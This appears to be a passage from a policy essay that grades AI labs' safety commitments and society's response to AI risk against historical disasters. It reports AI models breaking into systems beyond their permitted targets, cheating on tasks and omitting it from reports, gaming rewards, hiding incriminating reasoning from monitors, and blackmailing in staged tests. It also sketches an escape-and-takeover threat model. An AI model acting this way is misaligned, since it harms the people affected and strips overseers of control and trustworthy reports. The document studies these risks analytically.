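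Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen." It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

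Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead, and the promise holds only while it believes the lead is significant. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched. Neither situation includes a close race against a careless rival, where a promise would matter most. In such a race, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

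OpenAI loosened its rules earlier. It had said it would release nothing that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition still allows a large drop in protection. If protection were scored out of 100 and a careless rival scored 40, OpenAI could go from 80 to 41 and still meet it. Much therefore depends on how strictly OpenAI judges the overall risk.

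Anthropic's argument has some force, since a company that stops alone may achieve little. But any company can make the same argument, including careless ones. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not.

The delays of 2026 are the best counterevidence, because they show that companies will sometimes slow down without a law requiring it, but the delays were short. In eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race." In August, while OpenAI was pausing some of its work, Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

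### Getting used to danger: high

In July, Anthropic described break-ins by its models as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but it withdrew that judgment in September. The models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic had reported milder versions of both behaviors when it released earlier models, so it did not consider these "categorically new failure modes." NASA similarly came to treat an unexpected burn as a known problem.

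Anthropic then ran a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 did worst, taking a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This is progress, although Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation predicts real behavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its new model, Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. But Astra was also the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for hacking, and it was better at keeping incriminating thoughts out of the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors.

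Comparing a model with its predecessor, like comparing one scorched ring with another, can show improvement but not whether the model is safe. Tests against a fixed standard are also becoming less informative. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low." Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in ability.

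AI models misbehave often enough in everyday work that it seems ordinary. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that often cheat on very difficult tasks and don't mention it in their reports. The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied the idea of normalization of deviance to another weakness, models' vulnerability to attacks that hide instructions in text they will read. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, wonders whether anyone will care about such attacks until one does enough economic damage to make headlines.

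Some alarming behavior deserves a calm response. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that many of the worst examples, such as models blackmailing people, come from staged experiments that are easy to misread. The companies have also responded to warning signs in ways that NASA did not before Challenger. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training after it saw a model gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. After the break-ins, it searched 481 million transcripts for more break-ins.

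These efforts might have justified a moderate grade if people had always acted on the findings. But Anthropic also found that its human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Imagination: low

Before September 11, American leaders had not imagined an attack that would kill thousands, but people have imagined much worse from AI for a century, beginning with a 1920 Czech play in which robots exterminate humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of prominent people, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

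People have been worse at imagining how fast AI would improve. Early predictions were too optimistic. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reissued survey from 2012–13, found that the typical expert gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040.

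More recent forecasts have erred the other way. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The public and superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, but the companies passed that figure by July. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on a hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

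This record should make people slower to dismiss a warning just because it seems premature. It is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, since someone can underestimate AI's skill at mathematics and still be right that it won't kill anyone.

People more often fail to imagine the details of what could go wrong. Nothing in Anthropic's testing before release suggested that the break-ins would happen, partly because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Such gaps can cause accidents, but they would not by themselves stop officials from understanding a warning about AI.

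### Decay: moderate

Official interest in AI safety faded quickly after 2023. That November, Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." By February 2025, the series had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration. The next meeting, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the "AI Impact Summit."

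Britain and the United States also renamed their AI Safety Institutes. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. President Trump had already revoked a 2023 order that required developers to give the government their safety test results.

The new names make the decline look larger than it is, because the British institute kept testing models. In August 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. A change of government also explains much of the American shift, so that shift is not a clear example of forgetting.

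Concern returned in April 2026, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws in widely used software that nobody had noticed for nearly two decades. Axios credits that disclosure with pushing the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. Further incidents followed within months. If attention halves every three years, it falls only 11% in six months, so frequent incidents can keep it high. A successful slowdown would prevent these incidents, and after a quiet year people might decide that the slowdown had been unnecessary.

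### Three features with weak parallels

AI company leaders warn about their own product and keep building it, and nobody in the historical cases was in quite that position. Morton Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and DuPont spent years disputing the case against CFCs. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A month later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that reading a model's written reasoning was becoming a less effective way to catch misbehavior, according to Fortune (2026).

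AI developers see the evidence of danger first, which makes their warnings more credible. But a listener may reason that anyone who truly believed the warning would stop building. Developers can reply that their competitors would continue without them, which is a good answer but sounds like an excuse. The two effects on credibility roughly cancel, so its grade stays moderate.

The time to act may also be much shorter than the eight-year median in the earlier failures. Amodei argues AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. In June, he thought the government's first steps were already at least a year behind. If he is right, a body that lacks the authority to stop a model will not get that authority in time. This raises the grade for responsibility to high. The grade for decay falls to low, because attention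 would have to last only months.

Finally, the worst AI catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it, whereas NASA could redesign the booster joint after Challenger. Suppose each new model carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe that nobody survives. Over 50 models, the chance of catastrophe is 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), yet a company that had released 49 of them safely would have a perfect safety record. This makes getting used to danger, already graded high, a more serious problem. The grade for imagination rises to moderate, because people who picture the danger wrongly cannot learn their mistake from experience.

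| Cause | Grade on the evidence so far | Grade if the three features hold |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before harm | High | High |
| Credibility | Moderate | Moderate |
| Responsibility | Moderate | High |
| Competition | High | High |
| Getting used to danger | High | High |
| Imagination | Low | Moderate |
| Decay | Moderate | Low |

A skeptic will object that this assumes what it needs to show. The builders are visibly warning, but nobody has demonstrated that only months remain or that AI could cause an unrecoverable disaster. Progress may slow, and people would probably learn what to fix from smaller accidents first. To cause extinction, an AI system would need goals that conflict with ours, and would then have to escape control, avoid detection, obtain the means to kill and defeat any resistance. If each of those five steps had a 30% chance, the chance of all five happening would be about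 0.2%.

People who fear the worst reply that the steps are linked, since a system able to escape undetected could probably do the rest. If the first step has a 30% chance and each of the others then has an 80% chance, the chance of all of them happening is 12%. We can't tell from past disasters which set of numbers is closer to the truth. A skeptic can therefore reasonably use only the first column of grades, but three of the grades in that column are still "high", and those three are based on what the companies have already done.
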